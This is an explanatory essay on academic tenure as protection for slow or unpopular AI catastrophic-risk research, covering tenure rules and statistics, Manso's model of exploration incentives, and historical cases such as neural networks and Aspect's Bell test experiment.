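# Tenure as protection for unpopular and long-horizon AI risk research

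## What tenure protects and which AI research is at issue

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency, and only after due process. It is the standard senior post for professors in the United States and Canada. Its defenders say professors who cannot easily lose their jobs are free to study questions their colleagues think foolish, spend years on one problem, and speak publicly against powerful interests. Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) can require any of these freedoms, so young academics who want to do it often ask whether to get tenure first.

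American tenure rules come largely from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which academics founded in 1915. Before 1940, tenure usually came with the rank of full professor, and universities could keep junior teachers on one-year contracts indefinitely. The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed with an association of colleges, set a probationary period of fixed length, with tenure for everyone the university keeps afterward. It is still the model for most American universities.

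### From doctorate to tenure

The path to tenure starts with a doctorate. The median recipient in the United States in 2024 was 31.4 years old, and 30.8 in computer and information sciences, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*. Many graduates then spend some years as postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, usually in a senior scientist's group, though in some fields people go straight to a faculty job.

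If that job is on the tenure track, it normally carries the title of assistant professor and begins the probationary period. The 1940 rules cap probation at seven years and require a year's notice for anyone the university will not keep, so it must decide by the end of the sixth year. In an AAUP (2022) survey of chief academic officers at four-year institutions with a tenure system, 96.8 percent of institutions had a fixed probationary period, with a mean length of 5.7 years. Most also let a candidate stop the clock for a year or two for family reasons.

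Near the end of probation, the candidate submits a file covering publications, teaching evaluations and other service. The department asks experts at other universities for letters on the quality of the research. Colleagues in the department vote, and then a college committee, a dean and the university's leadership review the case. The governing board usually makes the formal award. The Iowa Board of Regents' *2025-26 Faculty Tenure Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence at Iowa's public universities. A successful candidate becomes an associate professor with tenure. An unsuccessful one gets a final year and then has to leave.

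Economists call this an "up-or-out" contract. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues studied 12,611 American faculty members who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compared people who had reached it anywhere from 6 to 14 years after the doctorate. Someone who finished the doctorate at the median age would therefore get tenure between 37 and 45. Older survey data fit this range. Among scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in American academia in 2015, 18.9 percent of those aged 35 to 39 and 43.3 percent of those aged 40 to 44 had tenure, according to the National Science Board's *Tenure status of S&E doctorate holders employed in academia, by age* (2018). Both shares were higher in 1995, at 24.9 and 47.2 percent.

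Tenure is therefore rare in the first decade of a research career. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions*, 8,850 of about 101,800 people less than ten years past the doctorate had tenure in 2023, or roughly 9 percent. Among those ten or more years out, the share was 61 percent. Some forecasts of AI progress have horizons much shorter than ten years.

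The tenure success rate depends on where the count starts. The University of Michigan ADVANCE Program's *Tenure Outcomes for Assistant Professors by Gender and Race* (2026) counts from the date of hire. Of the assistant professors hired between 2003 and 2007, 59 percent had tenure there within ten years, compared with 73 percent of those hired between 2008 and 2012. The average time in the junior rank was 6.06 years. According to Penn State's *Faculty Tenure Flow Annual Report* (2022), 138 people entered the university's tenure track in 2014–15. After seven years, 54 percent had tenure and another 13 percent were still on the tenure track, some because of pandemic extensions.

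Tenure rates are far higher when counted from the final decision. In Physics Today's *When tenure fails*, astronomer David Helfand put Columbia University's success rate at 96 percent, and physicist Elliott Cheu reported more than 90 percent for the University of Arizona's College of Science between 2008 and 2019. Much of the difference comes from people who leave before the vote. Some move to better jobs, and some presumably leave because they expect to be denied tenure, but Michigan's personnel records do not separate the two groups. For a first-year assistant professor choosing a research topic, the rate from hire is probably the better guide, since a thin record in the third or fourth year can end a candidacy before anyone votes on it.

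### Two purposes and three freedoms

In the 1940 text, the two associations called tenure a means to two ends: freedom of teaching, research and activity outside the university, and enough economic security to draw able people into the profession. The second gets less attention in debates about controversial research, but it is relevant to them because an academic salary often competes with a much larger one in industry.

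Academic freedom, as the AAUP and its partner defined it, has three parts:

- **Research.** Professors may investigate what they choose and publish the results, provided they do their other duties adequately. Paid research for outsiders needs an understanding with the university.
- **Teaching.** They may discuss their subject freely in the classroom, but should not keep bringing in controversial matter that has nothing to do with it.
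- **Extramural speech.** When they speak or write as citizens, the university may not censor or discipline them. In return they should be accurate, show restraint, and make clear that they do not speak for the institution.

Administrators could negate the freedom by reading the duty of restraint broadly, but the AAUP has since narrowed the duty. Under a 1964 interpretation, which the association added to the text in 1970, a university cannot dismiss a professor for an opinion expressed as a citizen unless the opinion "clearly demonstrates the faculty member's unfitness to serve."

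On paper, an assistant professor on probation has all of these freedoms too, but tenure puts the burden of proof on the university. A university that wants to drop a probationer can decline to renew the appointment. Under the AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1957, last revised in 2023), the probationer can ask for the reasons and can complain that the university did not consider the case adequately, but the faculty committee hearing the complaint may not substitute its own judgment of the work for the department's. To dismiss a tenured professor, the university has to bring written charges and prove them before an elected faculty committee by "clear and convincing evidence." The professor may have counsel and cross-examine witnesses. If the committee finds for the professor and the president disagrees, the president has to give written reasons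 before the governing board decides.

Tenured professors can still lose their jobs, on three main grounds. The AAUP accepts:

- **Adequate cause**, which must relate directly and substantially to fitness as a teacher or researcher. Incompetence and serious misconduct fall here.
- **Financial exigency**, a crisis so severe that it threatens the academic integrity of the whole institution and that milder measures cannot relieve.
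- **Closure of a program or department**, for lasting educational reasons and not because of a temporary dip in enrollment. The university must first try to place the professor in another suitable post.

These are recommendations, and each university writes its own rules. Iowa's regents, for example, list failure to meet employment obligations, program termination and financial exigency as grounds for ending a tenured appointment. Many universities also review their tenured professors every few years. The AAUP found that 58.2 percent of four-year institutions with tenure held such reviews in 2022, and that a review could lead to termination at about 27 percent of all four-year institutions with tenure. Several state legislatures have recently weakened tenure by law.

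### Who has it

Most American academics do not have tenure and are not in line for it. The AAUP calls their posts "contingent." These range from renewable full-time contracts to pay for a single course. The AAUP's *Data Snapshot* of fall 2023 compares teaching staff outside medicine at nonprofit institutions with estimates for 1987. The table's shares for tenure-track and full-time contingent posts were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

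| Type of appointment | Fall 1987 | Fall 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, tenured | 39% | 23% |
| Full-time, on the tenure track | 14% | 9% |
| Full-time, contingent | 14% | 19% |
| Part-time | 33% | 49% |

The association still used the fall 2023 count in the release *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession Now Available* (2026).

The number of tenured professors rose by about 6 percent between 2002 and 2023, while the number of full-time contingent posts grew by about 65 percent, so the tenured share shrank mainly because universities added posts outside the tenure system. Tenure-track posts, a young researcher's only route to tenure, fell by about 7 percent. Job security also varies a good deal among contingent staff. In 2023, about 85 percent of full-timers had renewable contracts, while about 76 percent of part-timers were on short terms with no right of renewal.

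Tenure is more common where most research happens. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, reports that 61 percent of full-time faculty at public research universities and 57 percent at private ones had tenure or were on the tenure track in 2024–25 (NEA 2026). But when the AAUP included part-timers, contingent staff made up about half of the faculty at the most research-intensive universities.

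### Canada and Britain

Canadian tenure resembles American tenure but has a firmer basis in contract. Most Canadian faculties have unions, and the strongest legal protections for academic freedom are in the collective agreements those unions negotiate, according to The Law of Work, a Canadian labour law site. The agreement in the University of Saskatchewan's *Definition of Tenure* is typical in defining tenure as a permanent position meant to guarantee academic freedom. The national association of university teachers, CAUT (2015), is stricter than its American counterpart on two points. It rejects all reviews of tenured staff, and it does not accept program closure as a reason to end an appointment, saying the university must instead move the professor to another tenured post. Individual agreements may fall short of the association's standard.

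The *Education Reform Act 1988* ended traditional tenure for new appointments at British universities. It set up commissioners to rewrite university statutes so that every university could dismiss academic staff for redundancy, which means that the university has stopped doing, or needs less of, the kind of work the person does. The change applied to anyone appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987. Staff already in post kept their old protection as long as they stayed at the same grade. The University of Leicester's rules still contain that exemption, although a lecturer who was 30 in 1987 would now be close to 70.

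Parliament told the commissioners to have regard to the need for academics to put forward "controversial or unpopular opinions" without risking their jobs. A British academic with a permanent contract, which usually follows about three years of probation at the older universities, therefore has some protection for saying unwelcome things. The academic has much less protection if the university decides that it no longer wants the line of research.

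### AI risk research and what it might need from tenure

AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. Some of it is technical, such as developing methods to detect whether an AI system is deceiving the people who supervise it. Some belongs to philosophy, law, economics or political science, such as designing treaties to limit dangerous systems. Research on biased hiring software or on AI and privacy doesn't count unless it deals with harm on that scale. Much AI risk research takes place in companies and nonprofit organisations, which do not offer tenure, so tenure matters only for the research done at universities.

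Tenure might protect an AI risk researcher in three ways, and a researcher can need one without the others. For example, someone who writes a public warning in an afternoon may not need protection for long projects, but someone working on a fashionable topic may need it because the research can take ten years.

**Choosing an unpopular question.** A computer scientist may want to study whether an AI system trained to pursue a goal would learn to resist being switched off, in a department where most colleagues regard this as science fiction. The risk to the researcher's job comes from peers, who vote on tenure and write the outside letters. Freedom of research covers the choice of question in principle, but a department can always justify denying tenure by saying the work is weak. After tenure, the same colleagues no longer decide whether the researcher keeps the job, though they still referee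 papers and grant applications.

**Working for years without results.** Long-horizon research is work that nobody expects to produce results within one round of grants or one probationary period. For example, a mathematician might try to work out when a system that rewrites its own code would keep the aims its designers gave it. Colleagues may think the problem is excellent, and the mathematician may still have nothing to publish after six years. The 1940 text contains no separate freedom to be slow, but a permanent job removes the deadline. Tripodi and colleagues point out that mRNA vaccines and AI itself came after years of failure or stagnation, and that job security may encourage researchers to make larger bets of this kind.

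**Warning the public.** A machine learning professor might testify to a legislative committee that a company is training systems it cannot control, when that company funds several of the department's doctoral students. The pressure in such a case is more likely to come from administrators, donors or politicians than from other scientists, and it may come quickly. If the professor testifies as a citizen, the testimony is extramural speech, and the university would have to show that the professor is unfit for the post before dismissing them over it. An assistant professor who gave the same testimony would have the same freedom under the 1940 rules but would still face a tenure vote.

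## The case that tenure frees researchers for unpopular and slow work

Economists have found reasons why a university might promise to keep employing someone through years of failure. The reason most relevant to risky research comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). Most earlier research on pay dealt with employees who slack off or divert resources. *Motivating Innovation* considers employees who work hard on something familiar because a new approach would probably fail.

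### Why performance pay discourages exploration

Manso's model has an employer, an employee and two periods of work, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the employee can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. Shirking rarely leads to success. Economists call using the conventional method "exploitation" and trying the new one "exploration." The employer sees whether the work succeeded but not which option the employee chose.

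Let p₁ be the chance of success with the conventional method and p₂ the unknown chance with the new one. Manso assumes that

E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success],

where E stands for the expected value. The new method starts out as the worse bet, but one success would make it the better one. A sensible explorer tries the new method first, stays with it after a success, and goes back to the conventional method after a failure. Over two periods this gives more successes on average than the conventional method alone if

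E[p₂] + E[p₂] × E[p₂ | success] + (1 − E[p₂]) × p₁ > 2p₁.

The first term on the left is the chance of success in the first period. The other two terms together give the chance of success in the second period, whether or not the first attempt worked. An explorer gives up something early in return for information that is useful later.

Now suppose the employer pays a bonus for every success. In the first period the conventional method is more likely to earn the bonus, so the employee has a reason not to explore, even if exploring would produce more in the long run. Manso worked out the cheapest set of payments that would make the employee explore anyway:

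- The employer pays nothing for an early success by itself, since the conventional method produces early successes more often. It's better to wait and see whether a second success follows.
- Two successes in a row earn a large reward at the end.
- A failure followed by a success also earns something, because otherwise an employee who had failed once would stop trying.
- An early failure may itself earn a payment. This happens when the exploration is "radical," meaning that an early failure is stronger evidence than two successes that the employee tried something new.

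Under these payments, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. In radical cases, even two failures can pay better than an early success followed by a failure. Paying for failure also tempts people to do nothing, so the employer has to combine it with a reward for late success.

The employer must also commit to all this in advance. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for conventional work, but Manso proved that it can never match the best long contract for exploration. In some cases short contracts cannot induce exploration at all, because a bonus for early success leads the employee to use the conventional method and a bonus for early failure leads the employee to shirk. A university that renews its researchers' contracts year by year faces roughly this problem.

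In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also discourages exploration, because the conventional method is the best way to avoid an early failure. The employer should fire people more readily than their prospects alone would justify if the main temptation is to shirk, but if it is to play safe, the employer should keep people after a failure even when letting them go would be cheaper at that point. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of a commitment to keep people after failure, and adds that researchers usually have some years of protection before tenure too.

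The argument therefore depends on professors being more inclined to play it safe than to stop working. This seems plausible for people who have finished a doctorate and survived about six years of probation, although some surely do stop working. Tripodi and colleagues have used publication records to test whether professors take more risks once they have tenure.

### A worked example

A small example, with three periods instead of the two in Manso's model, shows how dismissal can reverse a researcher's choice. Suppose a career consists of three six-year periods, and the researcher wants as many successful periods as possible.

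Research on a safe topic succeeds in half of all stretches. A risky idea has a 30 percent chance of being right. If it is right, research on it succeeds in every stretch. If it is wrong, the research fails, and the researcher learns this by the end of the first stretch and returns to the safe topic.

A researcher with a secure job can expect 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 successes from the safe topic. The risky idea gives three successes if it is right. If it is wrong, the researcher spends the two remaining stretches on the safe topic and averages one success. The expected total for the risky idea is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

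Now suppose the university dismisses anyone who fails in the first stretch and keeps everyone else permanently. A researcher who chooses the safe topic has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and staying, and those who stay average one more success, so the expected total is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The expected total for the risky idea is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, because a wrong idea now ends the researcher's career.

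| Expected successes | Safe topic | Risky idea |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after a first failure | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Secure job throughout | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the example, the researcher who can lose the job picks the safe topic, and the secure one picks the risky idea. Both are assumed to care only about average results, so timidity doesn't explain the difference. A bonus for success in the first stretch would push researchers further toward the safe topic, which succeeds in that stretch 50 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the risky idea. The risky idea also counts as radical by Manso's definition, because exploring it makes an early failure 1.4 times as likely (0.7 against 0.5) but success in both of the first two stretches only 1.2 times as likely (0.3 against 0.25).

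The example probably understates the value of exploring, because it counts only the researcher's own successes. Manso points out that when one team member finds a better method, the whole team can use it, so a team should accept more early failures than an individual would.

However, the security has to come early. With two stretches left, the risky idea gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 expected successes and the safe topic gives 1.0. A researcher who works on safe topics until tenure may then have too little time left for exploring to be worthwhile. A better chance of being right, or a more valuable success, would change this. But on these numbers, the case for protecting researchers from the start of their careers is stronger than the case for the tenure track, where they make their first big choice of topic under threat of dismissal.

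In *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2011) tested the theory in a laboratory by having participants search for a good business strategy. Those whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to discover a new strategy. Only 60 percent of the fixed-wage group and 40 percent of the performance-pay group ended at the best business location, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. The published version of the paper adds that the threat of termination can undermine innovation and that generous severance pay can reduce this effect.

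These participants made choices over a short session, so the experiment is weak evidence about careers. It also suggests that security is only part of what works. A tenured salary with modest annual raises looks more like the fixed wage than the best contract, so the reward for late success has to come from promotions, prizes and reputation.

An older economic argument holds that universities offer job security because research is risky and professors don't like to risk their livelihoods. Cater, Lew and Pivato, in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, object that other employers also hire cautious people for uncertain work without promising to forgive very poor performance. Part of this objection doesn't apply to Manso's argument, because the employees in his model don't mind risk and still avoid exploring when the incentives are wrong. But he also describes firms that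 encourage exploration through long-dated stock options and severance pay, so tenure is only one of several ways to encourage it.

### Hiring people better than oneself

Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, explained tenure as a solution to a hiring problem, unrelated to protecting risky research. A university president trained in history can't tell which young chemist is the most promising, so the university has to rely on the chemists it already employs. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he argued that most professors' research declines with age, while each new generation starts with more knowledge than the last. If the university could dismiss its weakest senior professors, a professor who recommended an excellent candidate would be "asking to be fired" some years later, a fear that tenure removes.

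Sports teams don't need tenure because managers can recognize young talent without asking the players. Hymie Rubenstein, an anthropologist at the University of Manitoba, objected in a later exchange in Policy Options that law firms do rely on their partners' judgment, yet compete hard for the best graduates without offering anything like tenure. Carmichael replied that a good young lawyer brings in enough revenue to pay for the new position, whereas a brilliant young philosopher does not. He said his argument applies only where the budget is limited and the existing staff have to identify the best people. He also conceded that tenure does not cure jealousy.

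*Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, calls this a much stronger argument for tenure than academic freedom but still describes lifetime tenure as excessive. Guaranteed contracts of perhaps ten years might serve the same purpose. They might also meet much of what Manso's model requires, since the commitment only has to outlast the early failures. But a professor in year eight would again have reasons to avoid hiring a rival or starting a long project.

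Carmichael's argument applies poorly to AI risk research while the field is new. A computer science department with no specialist in the subject may have nobody who can tell a strong candidate from a weak one. Tenure makes the professors less afraid of hiring someone better than themselves, but it doesn't help them recognize that person. They are likely to rely on signs they understand, such as publications in familiar venues and letters from people in neighboring fields, and these favor candidates whose work resembles their own.

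The limited budget is a further obstacle, because even a professor with complete job security may prefer to give the next post to their own specialty. Similarly, Carmichael wrote that when Canada created a large program of federally funded research chairs, many established scholars opposed it because they expected the newcomers to compete with them for grants.

Carmichael's argument becomes more favorable once the field has its first tenured expert, who can judge candidates and has little to lose by recommending someone better than themselves. The first appointment can therefore shape a department for decades, and a poor choice could do lasting damage. Carmichael admitted that his case for tenure fails wherever an outsider would choose better than the department's own committee. For the first appointments in a new field, a funder that knows the subject may well choose better, and because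 it pays for the post, the department need not argue over whose specialty loses a position.

### The freedom to fail

Deepa Das Acevedo, a law professor at Emory University, describes what tenure protects as "the freedom to fail." She told Barbaro Simovski (2025), in the interview *Tenure is About Labor Dynamics, Not Only Academic Freedom*, that people tend to accuse tenure of either breeding conformists or protecting renegades, and that the truth is somewhere in between. Academic work takes years or decades, so it needs jobs that last as long. This argument applies to far more people than the defense of controversial opinions does. For example, a professor who blogged for Maclean's wondered whether to start a book on *The Merchant of Venice* that he might turn out to be unable to write, and decided that tenure was meant for taking such risks.

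Research that offends people needs a different kind of protection from research that fails in this way, and Rubenstein doubted that tenure is a good way to provide it. He wrote that Catholic priests have secure jobs but little freedom to challenge orthodoxy, while talk-show hosts say outrageous things with no job security. Carmichael replied from his own experience as an economist that he could publish criticism of the finance minister, whereas a bank economist who did the same would soon hear from the employer about the need for a unified position. Free speech laws wouldn't help the bank economist much.

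The historian Alice Dreger argues in Social Science Space's *Take Away Tenure, and Professors Become Sheep* that tenure's main value is the atmosphere it creates across a whole university. She did some of her own most daring work without tenure, but she thinks that when most of the faculty feel insecure, nobody feels safe to upset anyone, and researchers end up producing what powerful people want to hear. If she is right, comparing individual professors before and after tenure would miss part of the benefit, because untenured colleagues also gain from it.

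### What the theory implies for AI risk research

AI risk research is often slow, and even its successes can be hard to see. If a researcher persuades a company to redesign a system that would otherwise have caused a disaster, no disaster happens, and critics can say that none was ever coming. In Manso's terms, the employer would record a success as a failure. Under performance pay or short contracts, good researchers in this position would leave or change topic, but tenure lets them stay and continue the work.

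But tenure also lets researchers with useless ideas stay, and Manso's model fits poorly here. His best contract combines tolerance for early failure with a reward for late success, and a university can't reward success it can't detect. He also showed that exploration needs prompt feedback, because an explorer has to know whether the new method worked before deciding whether to continue. Someone working to prevent a disaster that may be decades away, or may never come, could spend a career on the wrong approach without finding out, and tenure doesn't fix that. The problem is smaller for technical work that can be tested, such as a method for detecting deception that researchers can try on models they have deliberately trained to deceive.

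Researchers whose conclusions offend colleagues or funders may fear for their reputations as well as their jobs. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who now warns about AI risks, told University Affairs in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) that many people had worried but kept quiet for fear of being judged. Tenure protects researchers' salaries against such judgments but does much less to protect them from embarrassment.

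### Neural networks when they were out of favor

The closest precedent within AI is research on neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems. A neural network is made of many simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. For long periods, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on them, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for this work.

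At a press conference after he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton recalled that most people in AI had said neural networks would never work and had been very confident that they were a waste of time (University of Toronto, *In his words*). He found this "slightly annoying." He credited his mentors, his students, and Canada's main science funding council, which paid for curiosity-driven basic research.

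Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks long before he came to Canada. In the 1980s he worked with David Rumelhart on backpropagation, the standard method for training them, and with Terry Sejnowski on an early type of network called the Boltzmann machine. He spent five years on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. But according to Toronto Life, he was uncomfortable that the Department of Defense funded most American AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, or CIFAR, offered him academic freedom and a decent salary, with a position at the University of Toronto. Hinton told CIFAR that he moved in 1987 partly because of its fellowship.

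Geoffrey Hinton's University of Toronto CV lists him as a CIFAR fellow from 1987 to 1998 and again from 2004 to 2014. According to CIFAR, he set up a research unit at University College London between the fellowships and returned to Toronto in 2001. Universities therefore employed him for the six years he was not a CIFAR fellow, when the field had largely lost interest in his subject. This is probably the best evidence in his story that a lasting academic career helped.

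Bengio began with less protection. When he started graduate school in 1985, AI courses were about logic and rules. He told ACM ByteCast (2024) that no one at his university, including his supervisor, was interested in neural networks, and that he learned about them from papers until he met others at conferences. After his doctorate he worked at MIT and at AT&T Bell Laboratories, an industrial research center. He has been a professor in Montreal since 1993, according to *Heroes of Deep Learning*, and from 2000 to 2019 he held a Canada Research Chair under the federal program that Carmichael's colleagues had opposed. A university post clearly helped him continue, but he had chosen the subject as a student.

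LeCun owed more to industry. According to the University of Toronto, he did postdoctoral work in Hinton's Toronto laboratory and then went to Bell Labs, where his networks learned to read handwritten text. Few people believed the technique would work on photographs of three-dimensional scenes. Bell Labs did not give him tenure, but it had a practical use for the research, and researchers could check whether his networks read the text correctly.

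By the early 2000s LeCun, too, was moving toward a university career. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007), Bengio, at Montreal, and LeCun, at New York University, wrote that machine learning needed new algorithms for complex tasks such as vision and reasoning. Their chapter appeared in a book about kernel machines, the methods that had displaced neural networks, so researchers in the rival camp were evidently still willing to publish them.

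*Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) reports that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun came together in 2004, when Hinton founded a CIFAR program on neural computation. Bengio later told the Toronto Star that it was the worst possible time to propose such a program and that CIFAR deserved credit for the gamble. LeCun said in the same article that CIFAR had done a great deal to build a community. Tenure could not have built that community, since it pays one professor and does not bring scattered researchers together.

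Students had much less protection. Bengio struggled to convince his students to continue with neural networks, according to Analytics India Magazine. A professor with a permanent post can wait twenty years for an idea to work, but a doctoral student has to find a job in about five. Those who stayed until the field revived did extremely well. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their company the next year. Toronto Life reported that former students of Hinton later ran AI research at Apple and Facebook. Nobody seems to have counted the students who left the subject in the lean years or never found an academic job.

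The story supports the claim that lasting university posts can sustain work on an unpopular idea. Deep networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s, and about 25 years passed between Hinton's move to Toronto and the 2012 contest, long enough for a ten-year contract to run out twice. The story gives less support to the claim that researchers need tenure before they start such work, since all three men chose neural networks early in their careers. There is also a selection effect, since people retell the story only because the idea worked. Other professors presumably used their tenure to pursue ideas that never worked, and a fair test would have to include them.

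Neural network research also had two advantages that AI risk research often lacks. Even in the worst years, researchers could measure how many handwritten digits a network read correctly, so they knew whether they were making progress. Although their colleagues thought the work was a waste of time, no company or government had much reason to want it stopped.

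## The case for waiting until after tenure

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun took up neural networks early in their careers, but many senior academics would advise a junior colleague not to copy them. Junior scholars "often receive explicit advice to avoid controversial research until after tenure," Arnold (2025) writes in *Tenure on the Chopping Block*, for Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of opinion in universities. Arnold defends tenure against state legislatures that want to restrict it, but counts this advice among the system's faults because it encourages conformity.

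The argument for waiting is that referees, letter writers and colleagues tend to mark down AI risk research if they consider the question foolish, and a lost tenure vote can end a research career. After tenure the same work is much safer, and legislators and journalists will probably pay more attention to someone with a reputation in a respected subject. The advice to young researchers is therefore to build a conventional record first and study AI risk once they have tenure.

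A researcher can wait in different ways. One is to leave the subject alone until after the tenure vote. Another is to do the research now and delay only the public speech, for example by publishing methods for detecting deception in AI systems while turning down newspaper interviews about human extinction. A third is to do a little of both quietly, alongside mainstream research that fills the tenure file.

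### How large the penalty has to be

Rough numbers show how much harm AI risk research would have to do to a career before complete delay made sense. Suppose probation lasts six years, a tenured career lasts another 30, and anyone who fails to get tenure does no more work on AI risk. Let c be the chance of tenure with a conventional record and r the chance with a record in AI risk research. Someone who starts at once can expect to spend 6 + 30r years on the subject, and someone who waits can expect 30c. Waiting gives more years of work if

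30(c − r) > 6,

so AI risk research has to lower the chance of tenure by more than 20 percentage points. If the conventional chance is 70 percent, close to the rate for the University of Michigan's more recent hires, the chance with an AI risk record has to be below 50 percent.

A tenured year may be worth more than an untenured one, since a senior professor usually has more students, more money and more public attention. If it is worth twice as much, a penalty of just over 10 points justifies waiting. But if only the first ten years after tenure matter, as some people with short AI timelines believe, and tenured and untenured years count equally, the penalty has to exceed 60 points. The assumption that a rejected candidate gives up the subject also favors waiting, but such a candidate could continue outside academia, since companies and nonprofit organisations employ many AI risk researchers.

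People who follow milder versions of the advice give up less research. Someone who delays only public speech loses none of the six years of research, but gains no protection from reviewers who dislike the topic. Someone who works quietly on the side might still do one or two years' worth of that research, though their conventional record would suffer somewhat.

### Sean Carroll's rules for getting tenure

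The physicist Sean Carroll, whom the University of Chicago had denied tenure, wrote a detailed list of rules in *How To Get Tenure at a Major Research University* (2011), a post on his blog, Preposterous Universe. The rules are for departments that see themselves as among the top ten or so in their field, and Carroll warns that it is easy to find people who broke some of them and succeeded.

His explanation is that departments "hire on hope, and fire on fear." They risk little by hiring a new assistant professor, but tenure commits them for about three decades, and they worry most that the person will stop producing research. Colleagues treat any sign of other interests as evidence that this will happen.

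One of Carroll's rules is not to dabble. He says reviewers will compare a physicist's two papers in a second area with the work of people who do nothing else, rather than see them as a sign of breadth, and colleagues will suspect that the candidate's interests may wander. He also advises against becoming too well known outside the field, and quotes someone who was glad not to have hired a scientist who spent too much time in the New York Times. Even a textbook counts against a candidate, and Carroll thinks writing one was probably the worst thing he did for his own case.

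After tenure, he says, "you can do whatever you want," so a department needs to believe before the vote that the candidate wants to keep doing the same work. This makes the advice to wait awkward, because a computer vision researcher who plans to move to AI risk after the vote has to spend six years persuading colleagues that no such move is planned.

By Carroll's account, departments punish distraction; he doesn't claim that Chicago rejected him for holding unpopular views. His rules therefore affect the three ways of waiting differently. They support keeping out of the newspapers. They count against a sideline in AI risk, because a few such papers in a tenure file on computer vision are what he means by dabbling, but they don't count against working only on AI risk. Someone who does that may even find it easier to follow his rule about being known for one specific contribution, since a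 young field has more unclaimed ones.

Carroll also observes that departments recognize technical skill more easily than imagination. An assistant professor with a difficult experiment on existing models will therefore probably do better than one with an argument about the goals of future systems. Outside letters matter most, and Carroll calls it fatal if an expert replies that they have never heard of the candidate, which is a real danger in a field with few senior people to ask.

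### Bell's question to Alain Aspect

The best-known precedent for the advice comes from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales. The theory predicts that two particles that have interacted can give matching results when physicists measure them far apart. Einstein suspected that the particles carry hidden properties that fix the results in advance. In 1964 John Bell, a theorist at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, proved that if such properties exist and nothing passes between the particles, the results can match only up to a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts matches beyond that limit, so an experiment could test Einstein's idea.

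Most physicists thought there was nothing to decide. Bell kept his interest in the question largely to himself and wrote up his theorem only while on leave at American universities, according to *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics.

In 1975 Alain Aspect, a young French physicist, went to Geneva to describe a planned experiment to John Bell. In his Nobel *Banquet speech*, Aspect (2022) recalled that Bell's first words were "Do you have a permanent position?" Bell explained that other physicists would consider the project a waste of time. When he heard that Aspect had tenure, he encouraged him to go ahead. In *Bell's Theorem*, Aspect (2002) had told the same story at a conference in Bell's memory, and added that people who raised such questions in the 1970s often met open hostility.

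The historian Olival Freire describes in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* how Aspect came to have that security. Aspect taught in Cameroon from 1971 to 1974 in place of military service, and then, at about 27, got a tenured job at the college outside Paris where he had studied. The experiment was to be his thesis for the *doctorat d'état*, a long French doctorate that he took after a shorter one. He had no training in modern atomic and laser physics, and he began alone, with borrowed equipment.

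Aspect published his results in 1981 and 1982. In one version of the experiment, hidden properties would have kept a measure of the match between paired photons within the range −2 to 2. He obtained 2.697, almost exactly what quantum mechanics predicted. An American assistant professor who started the same project in 1975 would have faced a tenure decision in about 1981, just as the first results were appearing.

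Aspect's story is therefore good evidence that a permanent job can protect slow and unpopular research, but poor evidence for waiting, because he didn't spend his early career on safe topics to earn the job. He had tenure at an age when most American scientists are still students, and he used it at once. It is also unclear from the story what Bell would have told him if he hadn't had a permanent job.

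Aspect also needed money for lasers, which tenure didn't provide. Freire reports that he needed several established physicists to sponsor the project and support its funding. David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, wrote in Nautilus' *They Probed Quantum Entanglement While Everyone Shrugged* (2022) that colleagues were indifferent to the 1982 result, and that Aspect turned to other areas of physics for several years. A tenured physicist could wait for recognition without risking their job.

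### John Clauser and his contemporaries

John Clauser had run the first such experiment a decade earlier, without a permanent job. He came across Bell's paper as a doctoral student at Columbia University in the 1960s. In *Nobel physics winner wanted to topple quantum theory he vindicated* (Ahmed, 2022), Clauser says his supervisor considered it a distraction from his work in astrophysics. He finished his astrophysics thesis and then took a temporary research post at Berkeley. According to AIP, the support of the eminent physicist Charles Townes got him a doctoral student there, Stuart Freedman, to work with.

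The two published their result in 1972. It confirmed quantum mechanics, which Clauser had hoped to prove wrong. He said in Live Science's *Nobody took John F. Clauser's quantum experiments seriously* (2022) that people called it a nice experiment and suggested he start doing "some real physics."

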